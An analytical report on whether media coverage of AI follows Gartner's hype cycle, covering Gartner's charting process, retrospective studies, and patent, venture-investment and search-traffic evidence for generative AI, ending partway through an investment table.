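# Does AI coverage follow a hype cycle, and what does that do to risk perception?

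## What a hype cycle is and what would count as finding one

A hype cycle is a pattern in which expectations of a new technology climb fast, collapse, and then recover more slowly as the technology finds real uses. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, drew the pattern as a curve in 1995. People now use the phrase in everyday talk about artificial intelligence (AI), usually to say that the excitement has gone too far and to predict a fall.

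The forecast matters to more people than investors, because the public and politicians get much of what they believe about AI from the news. If coverage rises and falls for reasons that have little to do with what AI systems can do, beliefs about how dangerous those systems are may rise and fall with it. Testing this requires first defining what the hype cycle curve plots and what data would show that the curve is wrong.

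### Fenn's curve

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes each of the five phases in terms of products, money and press coverage. The technology trigger is a breakthrough, demonstration or press release that draws publicity while only laboratory prototypes exist. Articles then speculate about the technology's effects, start-ups raise venture capital, and the first products appear, expensive and hard to use. At the peak of inflated expectations, vendors multiply and some early investors look to sell. Then the first products' faults start to show, press coverage turns negative, and the technology enters the trough of disillusionment. Media interest fades apart from a few cautionary tales, vendors merge or fail, and fewer than 5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology. On the slope of enlightenment, better products arrive and companies learn where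 the products work. The plateau of productivity begins at roughly 30 percent adoption.

Fenn's curve differs from an ordinary boom and bust because it includes a recovery. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a book chapter on how firms handle hype, contrasts it with economic cycles, which just go up and down. Gartner tells clients not to buy a technology just because everyone is excited about it, and not to drop one just because everyone is disappointed. The second piece of advice is good only if troughs tend to end.

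The usual reading treats the line as the sum of two others. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, name them as a hype of expectations and a technology S-curve. The first is a bell-shaped burst of excitement that people catch from one another. The second is the slow, then fast, then slow improvement of the technology itself. Gartner gives no formula for combining them, but a simple version would be

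$$E(t) = a\,e^{-(t-t_1)^2/2s^2} + \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_2)}}$$

where $a$, $t_1$ and $s$ are the height, date and width of the burst of excitement, and $L$, $t_2$ and $k$ are the final level, midpoint and steepness of the technology's maturity. When maturity comes long after the excitement, the line sags in between, and the sag is the trough. Let maturity arrive while people are still excited and the trough shrinks or vanishes. Set $L$ near zero and the line falls for good. So the two-curve idea does not by itself imply Fenn's shape; the shape depends on the timing. And with six adjustable numbers the sum will bend to fit almost any series that rises, falls and rises again, which makes a good fit after the event weak evidence.

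CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* also objects that the two curves can't be added without a rule for converting one into the other, because one describes attitudes and the other describes maturity. A defender could reply that both curves represent belief, one based on excitement and the other on results people have seen, but that reply works only if the vertical axis measures belief.

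### Visibility and expectations

In 2003, Gartner labelled the vertical axis of its hype cycle "visibility". The firm changed the label to "expectations" in 2009 because, according to the Gartner text that CIO Wiki reproduces, a technology in the trough can still be highly visible through bad press. In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the curve with Fenn, calls visibility a symptom and describes the quantity Gartner has in mind as "future expected value".

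Visibility and expectations can move in opposite directions. If one month has a hundred AI stories full of promised cures and another has a hundred full of lawsuits and cancelled products, visibility is the same in both months but expectations differ. Researchers can count articles, patents or searches, but each count is only an indicator, a stand-in for what people expect. In *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman (2023) complain that the model is unclear about whether it measures visibility or expectations. They also observe that academic tests of hype cycles have mostly used measures of visibility, the label that Gartner dropped.

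Fosdick (1992), in *The Sociology of Technology Adoption*, plotted usefulness and publicity as separate lines. Publicity meant things that could be counted: trade-press articles, conferences, analysts' talks and the vocabulary in vendors' advertisements. One example is DB2, a database program that IBM announced in 1983. It became usable in 1987 and dominated its market by 1990, but the press covered it most between 1983 and 1985. Coverage then fell because a database that thousands of companies ran every day was no longer news. In this account, publicity falls and stays low even when a technology succeeds, so someone who had only the article counts could not tell whether DB2 had failed or had become too familiar to report on.

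### Promises that change what happens

For Gartner's clients, inflated expectations are mainly something to correct for. The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, holds that they also help shape how technologies develop. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises supply the momentum for ventures that need money before anyone has shown them to be useful. In *Comparing technological hype cycles*, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine point to research on the "performative force" of expectations, meaning that a forecast shared by enough people changes what investors and governments do now, and therefore what happens later.

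Bakker and Budde, in *Technological hype and disappointment*, found that excitement about hydrogen and fuel cells set off a real innovation race, alongside a race in rhetoric. Hype of this sort can break a waiting game, in which each company holds back until another moves. Disappointment still followed, but the work done in the meantime was real. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is more critical of the effects of hype about AI that would match people across most tasks. It argues that emphasizing the benefits and downplaying the limits lends legitimacy to particular ventures and makes an uncertain future look settled.

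Investment is not a neutral measure, because funding can help a promise come true and withdrawing it can cause the failure that sceptics predicted.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), from the same tradition, defines hype in a way that researchers can apply to newspapers. The definition requires both hype rhetoric, meaning the language of revolution, breakthrough and superlatives, and a rise in attention. A superlative in one press release does not qualify, and neither does a surge of sober reporting. The rise is relative, so fifty articles a year can count as hype if there were far fewer before. Since fifty articles will hardly change public opinion across a country, Vicsek and colleagues reserve the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the total volume is also large.

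Some scholars use "hype" to include dystopian fears, but this report uses it only for positive claims and treats alarm about AI separately. It also distinguishes disappointment from other criticism. An article about a biased hiring program criticizes AI, but it counts as disappointment only if it says the technology fell short of an earlier promise. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) describes hype as a wave of rising expectations that disappointment frequently follows. It is safer to leave disappointment out of the definition, because if every hype cycle included it by definition, we couldn't ask how often it follows hype.

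### Attention to problems and dangers

Attention also rises and falls around subjects that nobody is selling. Anthony Downs, an American economist, described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). For years, only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then some event makes the public notice it, and people are alarmed but confident that society can fix it. They learn what the fix would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest fades as some people get discouraged and others get bored, and a newer issue takes its place. For a long time afterwards, interest in the old problem occasionally revives, and the agencies and programmes set up when interest was high often keep running.

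Downs's cycle starts much like Fenn's curve, but expectations in Gartner's account drop because the product disappoints, whereas Downs says interest can drop even when the problem is as bad as ever. So if coverage of AI's dangers fades, that isn't evidence that the earlier alarm was exaggerated.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why hazards that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern and heavy economic losses. They treated news of a hazard as a signal that passes through a series of stations, including scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and neighbours, any of which can strengthen or weaken it. The reactions then spread, leading to new regulation or suspicion of related technologies. The framework has no timetable or standard curve. It is useful here because it also explains how the public can come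 to worry too little, when the same stations that magnify small hazards mute a serious one.

Communication researchers distinguish two ways coverage might affect readers. Agenda setting is the effect of the amount of coverage on which issues people consider important. Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, such as its benefits or its costs. A month of stories about AI in hospitals might push AI up the public's list of important issues, whether the stories are favourable or critical. The stories might also change risk perception, meaning how likely and how severe people judge a harm to be, depending on whether they emphasise faster scans or missed tumours. Vicsek and colleagues warn that audiences rarely adopt a frame completely, because their education, values and experience of the subject limit its influence. Policymakers and the press influence each other, since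 officials read the papers and also give them stories.

### The rival patterns

Gartner's list of exceptions contains most of the alternatives to Fenn's curve. Linden and Fenn describe "phoenix" technologies, which repeatedly cycle through enthusiasm and disillusionment; "ghosts", which work but find too few users; extinct technologies, which a competitor displaces before they reach the plateau; and fast-track technologies such as text messaging, which spread with little publicity and skip both the peak and the trough. The list is sensible as practical advice, but if all of these count as special circumstances of the hype cycle, no technology's history could be evidence against the theory. Treating them as rival patterns makes it possible to test the hype cycle against data.

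| Pattern | Article counts | Tone | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak and recovery | Steep rise, deep fall, slower rise to a moderate level | Grand claims, then disappointment, then practical reporting | Boom, failures among vendors, new money for the survivors |
| Repeated waves | Several peaks, no settled level | Grand claims and disappointment by turns | Surges and droughts that recur |
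| Steady growth with noise | Upward trend with short, shallow dips | Mixed throughout, with no lasting turn to disappointment | Growth over many years, with ordinary market swings |
| Rise and permanent fall | One peak, then a low level for good | Grand claims, disappointment, near silence | Money leaves and does not return |

The columns need not match. Hype rhetoric and the volume of coverage can diverge, as Vicsek and colleagues note, and small bursts of hype or disappointment can occur inside a larger wave. They also report that critics dismiss Gartner's model as a folk theory, too simple to fit what researchers find when they study particular technologies. Even by Gartner's own count, most innovations do not complete the curve. Raskino told The Irish Times that about 40 percent of those the firm tracks reach the plateau.

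Time is a harder problem, because all four patterns look alike at the first dip in a series. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for a fast technology, five to eight for a normal one and one or two decades for a slow one, and Raskino speaks of ten to thirty years. With ranges that wide, anyone can explain a missing trough or recovery by saying it hasn't happened yet. For a fair test, researchers have to set the time window and the depth of fall they require before they look at the numbers.

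AI's history seems to show repeated waves. Researchers speak of AI winters, periods when funding and interest fell sharply after disappointed expectations. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes a first summer in the 1960s that ended in the 1970s, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised the simple neural networks of the day. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, brought a second summer in the 1980s, followed by a second winter. The 2020s are another summer. Linden and Fenn had already classed AI among the phoenixes in 2003.

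Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected sixteen illustrations of AI's history of summers and winters and rescaled each one so that its warmest point scored +10 and its coldest −10. Combined, they show a winter from about 1995 to 2010. None of the illustrations includes the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages readable by reasoning software, although research on it boomed in those years. The scores reflect how later writers depict the past and don't measure funding or press coverage. The rescaling also makes every illustration span the full range from summer to winter, even if the original showed only mild swings.

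Whether coverage follows a hype cycle also depends on what "AI" refers to, because the name has covered one technique after another. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen prefer to see many overlapping cycles where others see a single wave. Expert systems never regained their fame and settled into a niche, while neural networks produced the next boom. The same articles can show a fall and a recovery if the search term is "artificial intelligence", or one permanent fall and a separate rise if the search terms are the names of the techniques.

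### Distortion

Finding one of these patterns would not show that coverage had misled anybody. That takes evidence of distortion, which is a gap in either direction between what people believe and the best available record. Suppose the share of adults who think AI can carry out a serious cyberattack doubles after a month of heavy coverage. If AI systems gained that ability during the month, the public has responded to a real change. If they had gained it a year before, the public had been underestimating them. If they cannot do it, the coverage has misled people. The poll numbers would be the same in all three cases, so distinguishing them requires a record of what the systems could do and when.

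Such a record can consist of dated test results for abilities, and counts of incidents and injuries for harms that have already happened. Future harms can't be counted, so the nearest substitute is expert forecasts, which disagree with one another and are themselves expectations.

Scholars also differ over when the comparison can be made. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* argues against what it describes as the dominant view, that only hindsight can separate hype from fundamentals. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) uses a test that needs no hindsight, counting a claim about AI as hype if neither evidence nor rigorous theory supports it. This test doesn't depend on whether a prediction comes true, since a baseless one can come true, sometimes because of the money it attracted, and a careful one can fail. Whether a belief was reasonable depends on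 the evidence available at the time, so that evidence needs a date. For example, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* says the media and some researchers make unfounded claims, including that AI systems have general reasoning ability. That judgement covered systems up to 2024, and someone who applied it to later systems without looking at newer tests could easily underestimate them.

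## Checking Gartner's charts against what happened to the technologies

Every year Gartner publishes the hype cycle as a chart, with a dot on the curve for each technology. The charts go back to 1995, so a reader can follow a technology from one year to the next and see whether it travelled the whole curve. A few people have done this, but their results depend on where Gartner's analysts placed the dots, which the analysts decide by debating with one another.

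### How a technology gets its place on the curve

Gartner produces more than 130 of these charts a year, covering over 1,900 innovations, according to its *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. Much of what outsiders know about the process comes from fieldwork that Pollock describes in *Appendix Research Design and Methods*. Between 2009 and 2024, Pollock's team conducted more than 140 interviews, over 26 of them with current or former Gartner analysts, and obtained eight internal documents on the chart's method. Pollock also joined the board of a professional body for people who manage technology companies' dealings with analysts. This role gave Pollock access that academics rarely get, but also made Pollock a colleague of some of the research subjects.

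In the interviews, the analysts described a process close to haggling over where each technology goes on the chart. Three or four authors sign a chart, but each dot has its own owner, usually the analyst who follows that technology. One analyst recalled owning four or five dots on a chart of about 25. The owner proposes a position, colleagues ask for evidence and object, and the group settles on a position they all feel able to defend. The evidence includes market forecasts, customers' experiences, vendors' presentations, press coverage and Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term. The analysts have no formula for turning this evidence into a position, and one called it a "judgment call".

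Gartner's analysts look at press coverage and searches when they place a technology on the chart, so a later match between the chart and those indicators is only weak evidence that the chart is right.

Vendors have a large part in this. They present their products and plans to Gartner's analysts in private briefings. Gartner reports more than 23,000 of these briefings, and more than 510,000 interactions with clients, on the web page for *2025年人工智能技术成熟度曲线* (2025), the Chinese edition of its AI chart. It also names sample vendors for most technologies on that chart, so a company has good reason to want its kind of product on the curve and in a favorable position.

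The analysts know this. They said that vendors try to define a market around their own strengths, and that newer colleagues can be so taken with a technology that they move its dot along the curve without evidence of wider use. Their main safeguard is arguing with colleagues, which should catch one analyst's enthusiasm but would be less effective against a story that vendors had told all of them. Gartner says it produces its insights "without input or influence from any third party", but it also lists conversations with technology suppliers among its sources. Both statements can be true only if "input" means a say in the conclusions.

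Each year, analysts move a technology's dot forward, leave it where it is or take it off the chart. One analyst said they never move a dot backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. But in 2024 Gartner moved back edge AI, which runs on local devices, and cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, after moving both forward the year before. Gartner now removes technologies from at least one chart after three years to make room for newer ones.

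These plotting habits limit what anyone can learn from old charts. If dots only move forward along a single curve, the charts can't record a second peak. A technology that grew steadily still has to be placed on a curve that includes a bust.

The chart can also affect the technologies on it. Analysts said that some vendors change their plans to suit the chart, and that large American banks had spent innovation budgets according to where technologies appeared on it. One client complained of buying too early because Gartner had expected a technology to advance faster than it did.

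### Looking back over old charts

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany wrote a retrospective of Gartner's charts because he could not find a useful one. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) covers more than 200 technologies from the yearly chart of emerging technologies. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had very different histories. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became commonplace. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition looked almost finished in 1995 but took decades more to mature.

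The Economist extended Mullany's work in an August 2024 column, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, which combines Gartner's placements over the years with the magazine's own calculations. It estimated that "maybe a fifth" of technologies completed the cycle, going from innovation to excitement, then to despondency, then to widespread adoption. Of the technologies that fell into the trough of disillusionment, it estimated that six in ten never rose again.

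The column also names technologies that skipped the bust. Cloud computing grew in a nearly straight line, solar power seems to be doing the same, and social media kept gaining users even as companies such as Myspace failed. By contrast, euphoria about Web3, a plan to rebuild the internet around blockchains, turned to panic, and Web3 had not recovered when the column appeared. These examples support the count, but the count is rough because the column does not define widespread adoption or say how many years a technology had to recover.

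Steinert, who worked with Leifer on the two-curve reading of Gartner's chart in 2010, later worked with Ozgur Dedehayir to search Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) found "incongruences" in Gartner's reports. They propose looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries inside existing models of how technologies age, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

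Choi and Geum (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Hype Cycle* that the chart has no quantitative foundation because it relies on expert opinion. They propose graphing each technology's technical progress, market and expectations, measuring the shapes of those graphs, and using a clustering program to group similar shapes. This is a better design than testing whether each technology fits one curve, because steady growth and permanent decline can appear as separate groups. The researchers still have to choose the measurements, which determine which shapes count as similar.

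### The Economist's figures for 100 technologies

The Economist's two fractions are easier to understand as counts out of 100 technologies. If a fifth complete the cycle, 20 go through the trough and come into wide use. If six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover, these 20 are the other four in ten, so 50 entered the trough and 30 stayed there. The remaining 50 never entered it.

This assumes that both fractions describe the same set of technologies, and that every technology that recovers goes on to complete the cycle. In general, the number entering the trough is

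$$T = \frac{C}{q\,(1-f)}$$

where $C$ is the number that complete the cycle, $f$ is the share of technologies in the trough that never recover, and $q$ is the share of recovering technologies that complete the cycle. The Economist supplies $C$ and $f$ but not $q$.

| Share of recovering technologies that complete the cycle | Enter the trough | Recover | Do not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 20 | 30 |
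| Two thirds | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Half | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If fewer than half of recoveries end in wide use, the calculation doesn't work, because more than 100 technologies would have to enter the trough. The figure of 20 technologies completing the cycle is also uncertain, since it is qualified with "maybe". If 16 complete it instead, and every recovery ends in wide use, 40 enter the trough and 24 stay there.

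The two fractions could also have different denominators. The Economist applies the first to "breakthrough technologies" that it traced over time and the second to everything that fell into the trough. If the second group includes technologies that were already in the trough when they first appeared on a chart, the two fractions can't be combined. Also, a technology that entered the trough in 2022 had little time to leave it by 2024.

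Some technologies outside the fifth that complete the cycle also succeed. The 50 that never entered the trough include some that spread without a bust, some that faded early and some that are still young. Raskino estimates that about 40 percent of the innovations Gartner tracks reach the plateau. If 40 of the 100 succeed and 20 of them went through the trough, the other 20, or half of the successes, skipped it. This is only a rough guess, because the two estimates come from different people using different definitions.

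*Artificial intelligence is losing hype* reports that technologists in Silicon Valley tend to take recovery after a slump for granted. On The Economist's figures, about two in five technologies in the trough recover, so predicting a comeback for all of them would be wrong about 60% of the time, and writing them all off would be wrong about 40% of the time.

### Missing technologies, hindsight and vague phases

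All of these counts include only technologies that Gartner put on a chart. Its analysts select technologies that they expect clients to care about, and they sometimes miss one. They left off the smartphone, and now teach new colleagues about that omission. Some commentators go further and say that the chart never tracked any of the technologies that changed the world. If big successes are missing, the charts make success look rarer than it is.

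The charts also drop technologies after three years, although Gartner says an innovation often takes three to five years to pass through the cycle. Many would therefore disappear before finishing it even if they all succeeded, and a researcher who treats disappearance as failure will count some successes as failures.

Popular accounts of the hype cycle suffer from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted, which makes recovery look more common than it is. The usual examples are Britain's railways, whose shares crashed in the 19th century before the companies finished the network, and the internet after 2000. People remember these because the technology recovered. Carbon nanotubes also had a burst of excitement, but few people cite them as a reason to be patient.

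Hindsight also affects the dates. Someone checking the 1995 chart in 2000 would have seen speech recognition as a failed forecast, while Mullany could score it as a late success in 2016. Once a technology has succeeded, it is also easy to call one of its bad years the trough. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that data like these, which record a mood, don't allow definite conclusions.

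The phases overlap. Gartner currently describes a technology as in the trough when early adopters report poor performance and low returns, and on the slope of enlightenment when early adopters see initial benefits. Different companies can report both in the same month. In July 2025, Gartner (2025) announced that generative AI for procurement (buying supplies for a company) had entered the trough. In the same announcement, its analyst Kaitlynn Sommers said the technology was making procurement more efficient and saving money, but that poor data hindered it. Another analyst could have used the same evidence to place the technology on the slope.

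### The chart as advice on timing

Gartner can answer that it never claimed every technology must follow the cycle. Fenn told Pollock's team that the chart began as a warning to buyers, and added that the greatest danger to a company may be moving too late. Gartner's analysts sort clients by appetite for risk, and might tell an aggressive company to try a technology before its peak and a conservative one to wait until others have fixed the faults. Gartner also acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way" and describes its publications as opinions in its small print, so one technology that never recovers does not refute its advice.

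But a company that times its purchases by the chart still needs to know the odds. Suppose it buys a technology in the trough, gains $G$ if the technology recovers and loses $L$ if it doesn't. With a 40 percent chance of recovery, buying pays on average only when

$$0.4\,G > 0.6\,L$$

so the gain has to be more than one and a half times the loss. A company that has tried the product and found it useful can ignore the average. Fenn's own advice is close to this: if a technology is valuable to you, carry on with it while others complain. That is sensible, but the useful information comes from the company's own trial, and the advice would be just as good without the curve.

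The defence also doesn't justify how people use the chart in public argument. A commentator who says that AI is bound to crash, or bound to recover from a crash, is assuming that technologies reliably follow the curve, and the retrospective checks suggest that they don't.

### Where Gartner has put generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, reached the peak in 2023. According to *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, a review of the charts by the software company Pragmatic Coders, it jumped straight there after the success of the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney.

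In June 2024 Gartner wrote that generative AI had passed the peak, "although hype about it continues", according to 404 Media's *generative ai hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*. That August Gartner put cloud AI services in the trough, and Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024) said that "AI hit rock bottom". Gartner's placement concerned one category of product, but anyone who took that sentence literally would have thought the whole field had collapsed, when Gartner had generative AI only just past its peak.

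BigDATAwire (2025) reported that generative AI was in the trough by August 2025. Gartner (2025) said attention was gradually shifting away from it, and put AI agents, programs that act towards a goal with some independence, at the peak. The speaker in Gartner's talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle* said technologies were moving quickly through the AI chart, partly because of heavy investment.

In January 2026 John-David Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, put AI as a whole in the trough "throughout 2026". In the same release, Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide AI spending would rise 44 percent that year, to $2.52 trillion. Lovelock was describing corporate buyers who want more predictable returns before they expand their use of AI, whereas Linden and Fenn described a trough of failing vendors and scarce users. More than half of the forecast spending was on infrastructure, so construction could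 continue even while those buyers were disappointed. Gartner's placements can't show whether generative AI went through a trough in money, patents or searches.

Gartner also publishes a chart for generative AI alone. In May 2026 Hwang, a reporter for Digital Today, citing the technology news site The Register, reported that none of the 30 technologies on that year's chart had reached the plateau of productivity. Applications such as coding assistants were on the slope of enlightenment, although Hwang also reported that more than half of the target markets had already adopted the technology. By Linden and Fenn's standard of roughly 30 percent adoption, the applications belonged on the plateau, so either Gartner had changed the standard or adoption no longer decided the phase. In July, Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) called large language models, the systems behind chatbots,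 the most mature technology on the chart and said that assistants and applications would reach the plateau soon.

During 2026 Gartner placed AI in the trough, generative AI applications on the slope and AI agents still at the peak. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60 percent expected to within two years. All three placements can be reasonable because they concern different things, but none measures what AI systems can do, and a journalist could use any of them for a headline about where AI stands.

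Gartner (2026) announced its newest AI chart on October 1, 2026. Some technologies had changed position on the curve, but the announcement did not give generative AI's new position. Gartner said that concerns about generative AI had moved from the models' abilities to the reliability of applications and the return on investment.

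## Patents, investment and search data

Patents, funding deals and internet searches leave dated records, so researchers can look for a trough in them without relying on where Gartner's analysts place a technology on the hype cycle. But all three are imperfect measures of expectations because they also respond to other causes, and they change at different speeds.

### What moves each indicator

Patents reflect changes in expectations of AI more slowly than investment or search data do. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after a company files it, and a grant can take years more, so many patents granted in 2024 cover work done before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. China accounted for 74.2 percent of the AI patents granted in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a change in Chinese patent policy could change the world total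 even if expectations of AI stayed the same. The United States had 12.1 percent, but from 2010 to 2024 American patents received more than half of the citations that later patents made to AI patents.

Venture funding moves sooner, because investors pay now for profits they hope to see later. That also ties it to interest rates. Investors value a payment $X$ due in $n$ years at

$$V = \frac{X}{(1+r)^n}$$

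where $r$ is the yearly return they demand. At 8 percent, $100 due in twenty years is worth $21.45 today, and at 9 percent it is worth $17.84. The value drops by about 17 percent although everyone still expects the full $100. Start-ups' profits are mostly far in the future, so rising rates can cut their funding even if investors think as well of the technology as before.

Search volume changes within days of a product launch or a scandal. It also follows the school year if students are a large share of the users. Google Trends, the usual source, scores searches from 0 to 100 relative to the busiest moment in the chosen period, so a new record lowers the score of every earlier peak. A fall in searches for a product's name can also mean that people now know where to find it. Press coverage of IBM's DB2 similarly fell once thousands of companies were running it.

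### Tests on other technologies

Campani and Vaglio (2014) reviewed the field in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* and concluded that researchers had had little success verifying the hype cycle, despite its popularity with companies. Earlier attempts, such as Järvenpää and Mäkinen (2008), had used news and publication counts. Campani and Vaglio wanted a mechanism that would produce the curve.

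They start with $C(t)$, the total number of research papers published in a field up to time $t$, and assume that it follows an S-curve. The number of papers per year, $N(t)$, then forms a bell. Their main assumption is that technology builds on all the knowledge accumulated so far, so that the number of patents per year, $P(t)$, is proportional to the total number of papers after a delay $t^*$. The hype curve $H(t)$ is the sum:

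$$N(t)=\frac{dC}{dt}, \qquad P(t)=p\,C(t-t^*), \qquad H(t)=N(t)+P(t)$$

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen complain that the literature describes only sketchily how excitement and maturity interact, and this model at least gives an explicit rule.

Campani and Vaglio tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), a technology for screens and lighting. They found between 8,000 and 9,000 papers in each of two databases and roughly 20,000 to 23,000 patents in each of three. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Papers per year rose to a peak and patents per year levelled off, as the model predicts, but the combined curve had no trough. They attribute this to the short delay between research and patents. They report very similar results for several other fields, including giant magnetoresistance, but saw only growth so far in graphene.

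They count this as a success for the model, which is reasonable for the two separate curves. The result supports Fenn's shape much more weakly, because the trough didn't appear.

Whether it appears also depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Papers and patents come in different units, so Campani and Vaglio set the highest yearly number of papers to 1 and the highest yearly number of patents to 0.5. Call that second number $w$, and let $r$ be the growth rate of the S-curve. Their equations then give a trough followed by a recovery only if

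$$r\,t^* > \ln\frac{4}{w}$$

Suppose papers stay above half their peak rate for ten years, and patents lag five years behind. With a weight of $w = 0.5$, the combined curve rises, falls and levels off without recovering. With $w = 1$, the same papers and patents produce a shallow trough and a recovery. Rescaling one indicator can therefore create or remove a trough in the combined curve.

Search traffic reflects buyers' thinking more closely than patents or investment do. Searches for hybrid cars followed a bell curve after the cars' introduction and early growth, with a period of positive hype and then one of negative hype. This is evidence for the hype cycle's peak and fall, but not for its later recovery.

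Rantanen (2016), in *Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies*, looked at more cases than earlier studies had. Rantanen used yearly counts of news articles on 16 technologies and concepts in the United States, Germany and Brazil, from the first available article to March 2015. Brazil had too few articles to analyse. Rantanen saw a strong resemblance to the hype cycle for two technologies in the United States and two different ones in Germany, and thought three others might be approaching a peak. So no technology clearly followed the curve in both countries. If the technology itself caused the curve, the curve should appear in more than one country, unless the technology reached the countries at very different times.

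### Generative AI and the missing trough

Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, used public data to check Gartner's placement of generative AI in the "trough of disillusionment". They took this placement to mean that investment and interest were declining because the technology had failed to meet expectations, in which case public indicators should have been falling too.

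The researchers used five measures: venture capital investment, start-up creation, website traffic, Google searches and worldwide media coverage. According to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez is an associate dean, venture investment in generative AI kept growing while venture funding overall slowed. The number of AI companies worth more than $1 billion also rose. Website traffic dipped in 2023 and then recovered. Media coverage went up and down, but the researchers saw strong growth overall and no boom and bust.

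Esade suggests that generative AI may have skipped part of the hype curve because companies released it as a free tool for individuals. A business that buys an expensive early product and finds faults in it has wasted money, but someone who gets a bad answer from a free chatbot has lost a few minutes and can try again when the next version comes out. Esade also points to constant improvements, which gave users reasons to return.

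The study is good evidence against a general retreat from generative AI, but it has limits. The five indicators overlap, since venture money both funds start-ups and raises their valuations. None measures whether companies were getting the returns they hoped for, which is now part of Gartner's definition of the trough. Mora-López and colleagues also describe their work as exploratory, meaning that they were trying out indicators rather than testing a prediction against a threshold fixed in advance. And because the article carries a 2025 copyright, its data can't cover a trough that began in 2026.

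The dip in ChatGPT's traffic is hard to classify without a threshold for what counts as a trough. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Traffic Declines for Second Month* (2023) estimated that visits fell 9.7 percent in June and 9.6 percent in July. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT website traffic declines for third month* (2023) reported a further fall of 3.2 percent in August, to 1.43 billion visits. The total fall over the three months was about 21 percent, which would be a trough if the rule required a fall of a fifth, but not if it required a year of decline.

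Mora-López and colleagues suspect that university holidays were a cause of the drop in traffic. Mezha.Media reported that traffic grew again in September, when classes resumed, and the number of unique visitors had already risen slightly in August. But holidays can't fully explain the drop, because the average time visitors spent on the site had been falling since March.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in Fortune (2023) that early adoption of the iPhone and Facebook didn't pause for the summer, even though college students were using Facebook. When a product is still spreading fast, new users outnumber those who go on holiday. By this argument, a visible summer dip means that growth has already slowed, even if school holidays explain the timing. Chollet was probably right that growth had slowed by mid-2023, but the autumn rise and the later growth that Mora-López and colleagues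 describe show that it had not stopped for good.

The choice of search term can also produce a trough in the data. *The ChatGPT Surge*, from the training company O'Reilly, reports that searches for "ChatGPT" on the company's platform fell dramatically in June and July 2023, while "Generative AI" rose to become the third most popular AI search term. A researcher who tracked only "ChatGPT" would have recorded disillusionment while interest in the wider field was rising.

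*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) uses a very loose rule for identifying a hype cycle. A program scored tweets about ChatGPT, Bing AI and Microsoft's Copilot from the first 100 days after ChatGPT's release, on a scale from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The average score peaked at about 0.37 around day 30, fell to about 0.24 a month later and settled near 0.27. Truong concludes from this that opinion had gone through all five phases of the hype cycle.

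That would put generative AI on the plateau of productivity in March 2023, when most companies had barely tried it. The scores stayed positive throughout and regained less than a quarter of what they had lost. Day 30 was also at the end of December, when holiday greetings may have made tweets sound more cheerful. Any uneven series has a high point followed by a lower one, so calling the lower point a trough will almost always confirm the theory. Anna Brattstrom and Hassan Hamadi studied 200,000 posts on the same platform from ChatGPT's first five months and instead found "an unusual event" that departed from the usual patterns of hype, according to the University of St Andrews' *Don’t believe the GenAI hype* (2026).

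### Investment and patents up to 2026

Investment in AI fell sharply, but too early to be the trough of a generative AI hype cycle. These worldwide figures from Stanford HAI are in billions of dollars. The last column also includes minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions | All corporate AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 175.4 | 360.7 |
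| 2022 | 113.0 | 121.4 | 253.3 |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 82.3 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 92.2 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 214.4 | 581.7 |

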